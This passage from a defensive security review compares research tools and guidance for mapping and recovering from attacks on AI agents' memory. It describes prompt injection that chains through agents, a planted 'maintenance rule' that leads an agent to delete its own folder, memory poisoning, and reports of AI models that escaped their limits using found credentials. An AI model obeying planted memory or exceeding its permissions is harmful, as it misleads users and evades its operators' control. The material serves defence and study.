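| | With the "acts as" edge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
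| Data stores the employee can reach | 3 | 1 |
| People exposed if someone steals the notes | 40 | 40 |
| Users whose sessions load a false entry | 40 | 40 |

Removing the edge does not protect notes that a thief has already copied, or correct a false entry saying that refunds no longer need approval.

The two 40s measure different things and needn't be equal. If the notes described 40 customers but only five employees used the assistant, a theft would expose 40 people, while a false entry would reach five users' sessions.

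Separate memories would reduce both numbers. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users that traced leaks between users to searches covering everyone's entries. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner or checking ownership before using the results could each block such leaks. Filtering wouldn't help against an intruder who copies the whole store, though, so a map should still show 40 people exposed in that case.

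### ATAG: facts, rules and agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, an existing attack-graph program, to applications in which several agents work together. MulVAL starts with facts about a system, such as which program runs on which machine, and applies rules to them. When all of a rule's conditions hold, MulVAL adds the rule's conclusion to its facts, and other rules can use it. The finished graph links each conclusion to the facts that support it.

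The main components in ATAG are the agents. Its facts record which agent receives the user's request and which gives the final answer, what tools and model each agent uses, which agents exchange data, and which lack safeguards such as input checks. ATAG takes the models' known weaknesses from a database that the researchers started, with 44 records based on three papers and their own attacks.

ATAG's first case study was a trip planner with three agents. The first works out the destination and dates, the second researches the place online, and the third writes the itinerary. ATAG's rules connect the agents' weaknesses in that order. The first agent doesn't check its input, so it can pass on a malicious instruction. That instruction can then lead the research agent to a malicious website, and the third agent may put false information from the site into the itinerary, which could send a traveller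 somewhere dangerous.

The second case study was a five-agent email responder that an attacker could influence only by sending emails. The two harmful outcomes in the graph were the attacker learning the agents' instructions and obtaining private information from the mailbox. Instructions are part of an agent's context, so ATAG can represent the theft of at least one kind of context as a separate outcome.

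Persistent memory hardly appears in these graphs. ATAG can label a link between two agents as direct output, short-term memory or long-term memory, but none of the rules for its case studies requires a particular label. The graph would therefore look the same whether one agent sent another a single message or left a note that the second agent would load for months. Memory also isn't a node, so the graph has nowhere to record that it holds notes on 40 people, for example.

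Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated, but they had written rules for those same attacks. The case studies therefore show that the method can describe an attack with several steps, but not that it would find one its users hadn't thought of.

### Agent-BOM: what lasts and what arises during a run

Agent-BOM, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, proposed in May 2026, gives memory and context their own nodes. The name is short for "agent bill of materials", after the lists of components that software suppliers publish. Its definition is

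*B* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, *α*)

- *A* is the set of agents in the system.
- *V* is the set of nodes.
- *E* is the set of directed edges between nodes.
- *α* attaches security attributes to nodes and edges, such as where a piece of text came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

The nodes form two layers. The fixed-capability layer contains what exists before a run and remains afterwards, including the model, its standing prompts, its tools and its long-term memory. "Fixed" is slightly misleading for the memory, because the agent keeps rewriting it. The other layer contains states that arise during a run: the goal, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and their results.

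On such a graph, the support assistant would have one memory node and a new context node for each session. A "reads_from" edge would lead from each context to the memory. If the assistant saved a note, a "writes_to" edge would lead from that action to the memory.

An investigator who found a false note could trace it back to the action that saved it, and from there to the context and the original email. To find whom the note might have affected, the investigator would look for every context that later read from the memory by following the "reads_from" edges backward. A standard search for reachable nodes follows edges forward, so it would miss those contexts.

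Li and colleagues built a plugin that draws these graphs for OpenClaw and tested it on four staged attacks covering the ten main risks on OWASP's list for agents. In one attack, an outsider got the agent to save a destructive command as if it were a maintenance rule. The agent retrieved the command in a later session and deleted its own working folder. The graph connected the outsider's message to the saved entry and the entry to the deletion, which would help an investigator who started with only an empty folder.

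The researchers report that Agent-BOM reconstructed all four attacks, but they give no detection rates and don't say how often it would raise a false alarm during ordinary work. The graphs also depend on detailed records, so the path will have gaps if the software doesn't log when an agent reads or writes its memory.

Agent-BOM is better suited to tracing alteration than theft because it records what happens as an agent works. The infostealer that copied OpenClaw's files did so without involving the agent, so the theft would probably leave no trace on the graph unless someone also recorded which other programs opened the files. The memory node would still help the owner see what the thief had taken.

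### MemSentry: scoring a note by what lies downstream

Agent-BOM helps investigators after an attack. In September, *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) proposed that software should estimate the possible damage before an agent saves a note. MemSentry then accepts the note, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it.

Part of the estimate comes from a graph of the systems that depend on each other. The attack radius is the share of those systems that a note could affect:

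attack radius = (systems downstream of the target + the target itself) ÷ all systems

Roy and Basu tested this on a simulated company with 20 assets and 28 edges. The asset with the largest radius, asset_15, has 11 other assets downstream, so its radius is (11 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.60. An asset with nothing downstream has a radius of 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05.

The attack radius has a weight of only 0.10 in the final risk score, but it also affects another part of the score, the projected weakening of the company's security. In an invented case, a partner company that has proved its identity but has no permission for any of the affected assets asks the agent to remember a permanent exception to a security policy. The table shows the combined effect by applying the paper's formulas and weights to two possible targets.

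| Part of the score | Exception for asset_15 | Exception for an asset with nothing downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Dangerous content | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Missing permission | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Projected weakening of security | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| Attack radius | 0.060 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.775 | 0.600 |

MemSentry quarantines anything that scores 0.70 or higher, so it would quarantine the note about asset_15 and send the other to a person, although the two requests differ only in what lies downstream.

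The graph in MemSentry has 20 nodes, all unnamed assets with randomly chosen levels of importance. The calculation starts from the asset that a note in memory concerns, so it can estimate what a false note might do to other systems. Memory itself isn't a node, so the graph can't represent the loss when someone copies the notes.

A team could add the memory and the sessions that load it to the graph, but the radius would then depend heavily on how the team drew them. Adding the memory and 40 separate sessions takes the support example from six nodes to 47, and the memory's radius is 41 ÷ 47, or about 0.87. If the team draws all the sessions as one node, the radius falls to 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, although nothing about the company has changed. A plain count of affected users avoids this problem.

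### How far to trust the simulated company

MemSentry generated the edges in its graph at random. It put the 20 assets in order and gave each of the 190 possible connections from an earlier asset to a later one a 15% chance of existing, which would average 28.5 edges. Asset_15 is therefore important by chance, and the graph can't show how far damage would spread in a real company.

GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 test scenarios. MemSentry caught every outside attack in the test set with each of four methods for judging content. But it quarantines everything from an unverified outsider regardless of the score, so this result is little evidence about the graph. The reported figures also imply that, with each method, it quarantined 14 of the 210 non-attack test cases.

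The attack radius could have little effect in these scenarios. Every source was either an unverified outsider, whose notes MemSentry always quarantines, or a verified insider. The formula assumes that a verified insider's note will not weaken security, so for insiders the radius itself could change the score by at most 0.055. The graph could have a larger effect through the permissions check, which also covers downstream assets. The scenarios included no source like the invented partner company, which falls between an unverified outsider and a verified insider.

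MemSentry did worse on ten pairs of requests with similar wording but different implications for security. In one pair, both requests asked to save a server's importance rating, but only one had the owner's approval. The best method judged both requests correctly in only three pairs.

Roy and Basu also describe a simulation that would compare how a system behaves with and without a given note, but they report no results. That comparison would be the most useful test of the attack radius, because it could show whether notes with a large radius do more damage. The existing data can confirm that the calculation works as designed, but not that its predictions are accurate.

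### Permission is yes or no, but influence is a matter of degree

An employee either has permission to open the ticket system or doesn't, whereas a false note in the shared memory will enter 40 users' sessions without necessarily changing all 40 answers.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of influence using harmless notes. In one example, a user told a shared agent that "last year" meant the past 12 months. The agent saved this and later applied it when a colleague meant the calendar year. Across three datasets, such notes changed the results of 57% to 71% of other users' tasks.

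At those rates, a note in the support assistant's memory would change 23 to 28 answers if all 40 users asked a related question, and about six or seven if only ten did. These figures may be too high, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks related to the notes. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model. The 40 on the map is therefore the largest number of users the note could affect, not a forecast.

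The rate also depends on what the memory contains, so a team can't assume that a percentage from a published experiment applies to its own map. The researchers tried rewriting each interaction before saving it, to remove anything that applied only to one user. In a workplace chat, this reduced the share of changed results from 57% to 6%. In two hospital databases, where the agent also saved code from earlier answers, the share fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%.

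Researchers have put probabilities on attack graphs for years. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) carries the likelihood of each attack step through the graph to estimate the risk to a whole network. When the graph includes a shared memory, this calculation has to account for steps that many paths have in common.

Suppose a hostile email has a 90% chance of getting a false note into the support assistant's memory, and a saved note has a 60% chance of changing a related answer. The chance that the email changes a given user's answer is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If all 40 users ask a related question, about 22 answers would change on average.

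But all 40 outcomes depend on whether the assistant saves the note. One time in ten, it doesn't, and no answers change. When it does, an average of 24 change. A program that treated the 40 paths as independent would calculate that at least one answer was almost certain to change, when the true chance is about 90%.

ATAG calculates risk scores by multiplying published success rates for attacks on particular models along a path. This could understate the risk when agents share a model, because an attack that worked on one agent might be more likely to work on the next. Every agent in both case studies used GPT-4o mini.

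Combining permission and influence in one score is also risky. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that share a memory in which each entry records its sources. The software first excludes every entry that an agent has no permission to read, then ranks the rest by relevance and by how trusted their sources are. When the researchers removed the permission check, every observed attempt at an unauthorised read succeeded, but the share of tasks with an acceptable outcome rose slightly, from 94.96% to 96.00%. The less secure version would therefore have scored higher on a single measure based on outcomes.

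Those results come from one run of 2,700 synthetic tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real companies. The two measures should be kept apart whatever the percentages are, because an agent can read a private note and still behave well afterward.

### A map that is out of date by Friday

An agent may add to its memory in every session. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) therefore defines memory as a graph whose nodes, edges and attributes are indexed by time, so Tuesday's memory and Wednesday's are different graphs. An exposure map that showed every memory entry would be out of date almost immediately.

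A team can map where an agent's memory is stored, who can read it, whose text can end up in it and which users' sessions load it. These change more slowly than the notes in it, which the map doesn't need to include. The map can also record how many people the notes describe, but that number needs regular updates.

After an attack, the team also needs the memory's history. Suppose someone plants a false note in the support assistant's memory on Tuesday and an administrator deletes it on Thursday. A map drawn on Friday would not show the note. If 12 of the 40 users had opened sessions in between, the team would need to find those 12 and check the advice they received. Agent-BOM could identify them if the software had recorded each time a session loaded the memory.

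If someone withdraws permission for a source, MAP-Graph marks the entries derived from it and restricts their use, but keeps them as evidence for investigators. However, Wang and colleagues reset the graph after each task, so their experiments don't show how well this works on a memory that has grown for a year.

### Counting the notes and their sources

Many of an agent's notes come from systems that are already on the map. Suppose the ticket system lists 200 people, including 30 of the 40 in the support assistant's memory, and an intruder copies both. Adding the two numbers gives 240 people exposed, but this counts 30 people twice, so the correct total is 210.

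Recording where notes came from helps prevent this mistake. MAP-Graph has an edge from each derived entry to its sources, so a program could follow the edges to find people who probably appear in both places and count each of them once.

The software also uses these links to restrict who can read a summary. If agents A and B can read one source and agents B and C can read another, only B can read a summary based on both. Without this rule, a summary could reveal a private document to an agent that doesn't have permission to open it.

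A person whose data is in both the ticket system and the assistant's memory may lose more when a thief takes both. The ticket might record only a complaint, while the assistant might also have noted that the person will be on leave next week. Merging the two nodes would hide this extra loss, so the map should count the person once but keep the ticket system and the memory as separate nodes.

Responders also need both nodes when they clean up, because if the assistant has copied a false statement from a ticket into its memory, they have to correct it in both places.

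A risk score can also count the same factor twice. MemSentry counts the attack radius directly and again in the projected weakening of security. In the partner company example, the radius accounts for the whole 0.175 difference between the two notes, but only 0.055 of that comes from the line labelled "attack radius". Roy and Basu may have wanted large radii to count heavily, but anyone who looks only at the 0.10 weight will underestimate how much the graph affects the decision.

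## How published guidance treats the agent

Several organizations that publish attack lists and advice for defenders now name an agent's memory separately from its credentials, though government agencies still give far more detail about the credentials.

### Separate entries for credentials and memory

OWASP (2025) announced its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials or access, and ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) covers poisoned memory and other stored material that influences what an agent does later.

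OWASP counts a corrupted memory as a risk even if nobody misuses a credential. In practice, its entries on corrupted memory and credential misuse overlap. *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes agents that keep credentials or session data in memory, where they can be misused in later sessions. A password in a saved note is a problem under both entries.

Theft of memory fits neither entry well. The intruder at NEAR AI copied chat histories, which does not poison them. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* comes closer to that case. It recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed, and links this to Sensitive Information Disclosure, an entry in OWASP's separate list for language models. A team that used only the list for agents might overlook theft when preparing for attacks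 on memory.

### MITRE's technique AML.T0080

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, lists memory poisoning under AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning. The technique covers both changing an agent's memory, which affects later chats, and planting instructions in one conversation thread, which affects the rest of that thread. Threads can also last a long time. If an agent works in a shared Slack channel, one person's hostile message can influence what it later tells everyone else there.

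insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, files the technique under Persistence. MITRE defines persistence as keeping access to systems "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". This is close to the revocation question, since a false note also survives a change of password. But the definition is about an attacker who wants to stay inside a system. Microsoft gave the planted recommendations the same number, although the companies behind them wanted customers and had no access to keep.

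MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", which according to insidejob means that someone has shown it in research or a controlled environment. Other techniques, such as stealing data through an agent's tools, are rated "Realized", presumably because criminals have used them. The technique still had the lower rating in the July 2026 version of ATLAS, five months after Microsoft's report. MITRE may simply not have revisited it, but the rating also fits Microsoft's evidence, which showed only attempts.

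MITRE has a separate entry, AML.T0083, for attackers who read credentials from an agent's configuration. MITRE considers these credentials valuable because they give access to systems outside the agent. It makes a similar but weaker claim about agents in general, calling them a valuable target because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary users.

MITRE's advice on protecting memory is more detailed than anything in the government guidance. Under the name Memory Hardening, it recommends that developers

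- check who is asking before any read or write, and keep users, agents and sessions separate
- limit how large the memory can grow and how often it can change, and set rules for keeping and deleting entries
- record the source of every update and keep a history that includes known good versions
- audit reads and writes that matter for security.

MITRE adds that filtering out hostile text doesn't replace any of this. Its work on the subject is unfinished. In August 2026, the *AI Agent Context Poisoning* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, had no digital artefacts linked to the technique.

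### What the government agencies emphasise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, that "identity is every bit as important as privilege". They advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and organisations to keep a registry of agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend that credentials expire when a job is complete and that a central service check authorisation again for every request.

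The agencies' guidance has no section on memory. It lists memory among the components that give attackers more to target and among the things to monitor. The agencies also recommend a way to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", but don't specify whether this includes the notes an agent has saved. If it doesn't, an organisation could restore last month's software and settings and the agent could still load a false note saved since then.

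The agencies broadly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This does protect an agent's contents, because an agent that never handles anything sensitive has little in its memory worth stealing. Few companies that let an agent read staff email are probably following this advice.

The agencies refer readers to Zero Trust Architecture for NIST's view. This general guidance covers verifying each access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It clearly applies to an agent's credentials but helps less with a memory file, where the agent is authorized to make the change and the problem is the text itself.

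### Memory as something to guard like a password

Idan Habler advises governing memory as strictly as passwords and identities. The Cisco researcher who described MemoryTrap for OWASP explains that anyone who can write a note in an agent's memory has some control over its later decisions, so memory deserves "the same scrutiny we already apply to execution paths, credentials" and other sensitive controls. The researcher also co-leads OWASP's work on ASI06, so Cisco's advice and OWASP's entry are not independent. Cisco also sells security products.

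Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, comes nearest to stating the stronger claim outright, calling memory "both an asset and an attack vector".

Comparing an agent's memory to a password works for some purposes. A company can restrict who may change the memory, record each change and review the list of people with access, just as it would for a store of secrets. But a password is an arbitrary string that its owner can replace in a minute, and nobody can replace a year of notes that quickly. Very few people should be able to set a password, whereas the memory is useful because many people contribute to it, including some outside the company.

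In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security software company Sophos tells defenders to assume that an attacker will take control of the model and to limit the damage with controls outside it. A poisoned memory entry is like a backdoor that opens in every session, so he writes, "Treat memory writes as security events and log them."

If each of the invented support assistant's 40 users prompts five notes a day, the log gains 200 entries a day, and nobody will read them all. The log is mainly useful if the agent acts on a planted fact weeks later, a danger that David Kasabji of the security company Conscia describes in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). By then the log may be the only way to find out where the note came from. It has to record which session saved the note and what text the agent had been reading, because the account that saved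 it will nearly always be the agent's own.

McKerchar calls credentials "the crown jewels" and describes two ways to keep them from an agent. In the simpler one, the agent asks for a tool by name, and a separate program fetches the credential, attaches it to the request and returns only the result, so the model never sees the credential. But the agent still writes the request, so a compromised agent might have the credential sent to the wrong place. In the stricter one, the separate program also writes the request, using a fixed form and a list of permitted destinations. The agent only chooses the tool and fills in the form's blanks.

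The stricter arrangement keeps the credential away from the agent's runtime, which is the software and machine the agent runs on. Someone has to define every tool in advance, so the agent can't improvise, and McKerchar found no single project that offers the whole arrangement ready-made. Neither arrangement would have prevented GitLost, because an agent can be tricked into misusing a tool (the confused deputy problem) without holding the credential behind it.

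If a company follows this advice and stores credentials outside the agent, an attacker who copies everything the agent holds gets only its context and memory. As the company protects its credentials better, the context and memory account for a larger share of the remaining loss.

### The case for limiting credentials first

Token Security's *AI Agents on the Loose* (2026) draws on five disclosures from July and August 2026 about AI models that acted outside their intended limits during testing and in several cases reached real organisations' systems. The company concludes that "identity determined the blast radius, including where it stopped."

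There are two main reasons to rely on limits to an agent's permissions. First, although the models got out in different ways, they spread by using credentials they found or created, and they got no further where a credential lacked the necessary permission or worked only from approved locations. Second, nobody can predict every route an agent might try, and it can try thousands, but a permission check works without such predictions. It gives the same result whatever the model intended, whereas a memory filter has to distinguish true text from false or hostile text, and plain false statements have passed such filters easily.

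This is a good reason to spend the first day on credentials, because a company can narrow a token's permissions in an afternoon and know exactly what that prevents.

But the incidents can't show that an agent's contents matter less. The AI models in them were the intruders, and Token Security measures the damage by how far they got into other systems. By that measure, copying an agent's chat history or planting a false allergy note does no damage. The company also describes credentials as the instrument in these incidents, not the objective, which leaves open what an attacker might want from an agent's memory. Token Security sells a product that finds agents and maps their identities and access, so it has the same kind of commercial interest as Cisco and Sophos.

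The two positions are compatible, and at least one organisation recommends parts of both. *OWASP Agentic Top 10 puts identity at the center of AI risk*, by NHIMG, an industry group that sells training on identity, advises treating an agent's set of credentials as "the real security boundary". In separate advice on memory, NHIMG recommends verifying important notes before an agent reuses them and making sure nobody can recover a credential from memory or a summary. It argues that corrupted memory often leads to an identity failure later, which seems right, although planted recommendations are an exception.

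### What to write down about one agent

The two sides' arguments imply different forms for a team to fill in, though neither side has published one. The table applies each form to the support assistant, which uses its maker's access and keeps one memory shared by 40 users.

| Question | What the identity-first view needs | What a team adds if contents are also an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Which credentials does it use? | The maker's access to billing records and contracts, who owns the credential, where it normally works from, when it expires and who can revoke it | Any keys people have pasted into conversations or notes |
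| Who can write to its memory? | Accounts with permission to change the store | The 40 users, plus customers if the assistant reads their emails |
| Who reads its memory? | Accounts with permission to open the store | Every user's sessions, other agents that share it, and the company that hosts it |
| What does it hold? | Whether it contains credentials | Whose information it holds, how sensitive it is, and how long it stays |
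| How can the team restore it? | Revoke the credential and issue a narrower one | Where the last good copy is, who may restore it, and how to trace notes saved since then |

The first column is easier to complete because most of the answers are already in permission settings. The second requires someone to follow the text. Both could sensibly go in the registry of agents that the government agencies recommend, and a team could start with the agents that have the most sensitive memories or the most outsiders writing to them.

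### Recovering after someone alters the memory

Suppose a hostile email leads the support assistant to save a false note on March 3, and an employee notices bad advice on March 20. The assistant saves about 20 notes a day, and the company backs up the assistant's memory every midnight.

The team would first revoke the assistant's credentials, in case the attacker also stole them or planted an instruction to misuse them. Published support for this step is strong, and companies have taken it many times, most visibly after the Drift thefts. But an assistant without credentials can still load the false note and give advice, so the team should also pause the assistant.

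A responder who closes a running session may lose the context that shows what the agent was reading, along with pending tool requests and results, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also describes as temporary. The team should copy the memory, the open sessions and the logs as evidence before changing anything. It can't rely on the chat history that users see, because attackers may edit or delete it to hide their changes, a technique MITRE lists. The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to their logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

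RAND's advice to purge old memory conflicts to some extent with MITRE's advice to keep a history of it. Keeping a history creates another copy of everything the memory holds, including private notes on 40 people, which a thief could steal. But a company that deletes old memory promptly may be unable to discover what someone changed. Keeping earlier versions for a fixed period in a store that the agent can't open seems a reasonable middle course.

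Whether the team can date the change depends almost entirely on what the company recorded beforehand. If the company logged memory writes, the team can search the log for the note and find its session and source. If it kept only backups, the team can compare each night's copy with the next until the note appears. If it has neither, the team may have to guess. OWASP has a free tool that helps with some of this. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes it as a program that sits between an agent and its memory, screens every read and write, and records each decision. It can also detect tampering by comparing digital fingerprints of entries, but only for entries that should never change, which excludes ordinary notes because they change all the time.

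PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* includes a gradual form of poisoning, in which many small false entries shift what the agent treats as true. Each entry might look too minor to investigate. Because the poisoning has no single date, the team would also have no obvious last good copy to restore.

Memory Guard can return a memory to an earlier snapshot, and MITRE recommends quarantining suspicious records or rolling them back, but deciding how much to remove is difficult. In the example, the last clean backup is from midnight at the end of March 2. Restoring it would remove the false note and everything else the assistant saved over 18 days, about 360 notes in all. Deleting only the false note would keep the rest, but some of them may be summaries or conclusions that the assistant drew from it. If the memory recorded the source of each note, the team could restore the backup and then add back the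 notes from people it trusts. Clearing the memory completely is simplest and makes sense for an agent that has learned little.

Other agents may have copied the note by then. McKerchar distinguishes poisoned text that stays in one agent's memory from text that reaches other agents through messages or a shared store. If the text has spread, the team would have to repeat the search in each memory it could have reached. Otherwise, the assistant might pick up the falsehood again after the restoration.

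Last, the team reviews what the assistant did between March 3 and March 20. MITRE recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, decisions and tool use, and NHIMG recommends recording which memory entries influenced which actions. Software can easily record that it loaded a note, but recording whether the note changed an answer is much harder. The team can list the sessions that loaded the note, first check those with consequential actions, such as approved refunds, and tell the users involved.

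Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, describes a free rule language that Cisco released in October for detecting suspicious sequences of actions whose individual steps look harmless. It could help if the note made the assistant take a series of unusual actions. It would be much less useful for a wrong answer about refunds, which involves no unusual action.

Revoking credentials is the only step that has long been used in real incidents. Tools and official recommendations exist for preserving evidence, tracing a change and restoring a memory, but none of these bodies reports testing the whole sequence on an agent that people had used for months. Reviewing later sessions has the least support, since the published advice covers what to log but not how to decide which answers to correct. The government agencies tell organisations to develop and test their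 own procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise".

A team could put a harmless false note into the memory of a test copy of its assistant, then time how long colleagues take to find the note, restore the memory and list every session that loaded the note.
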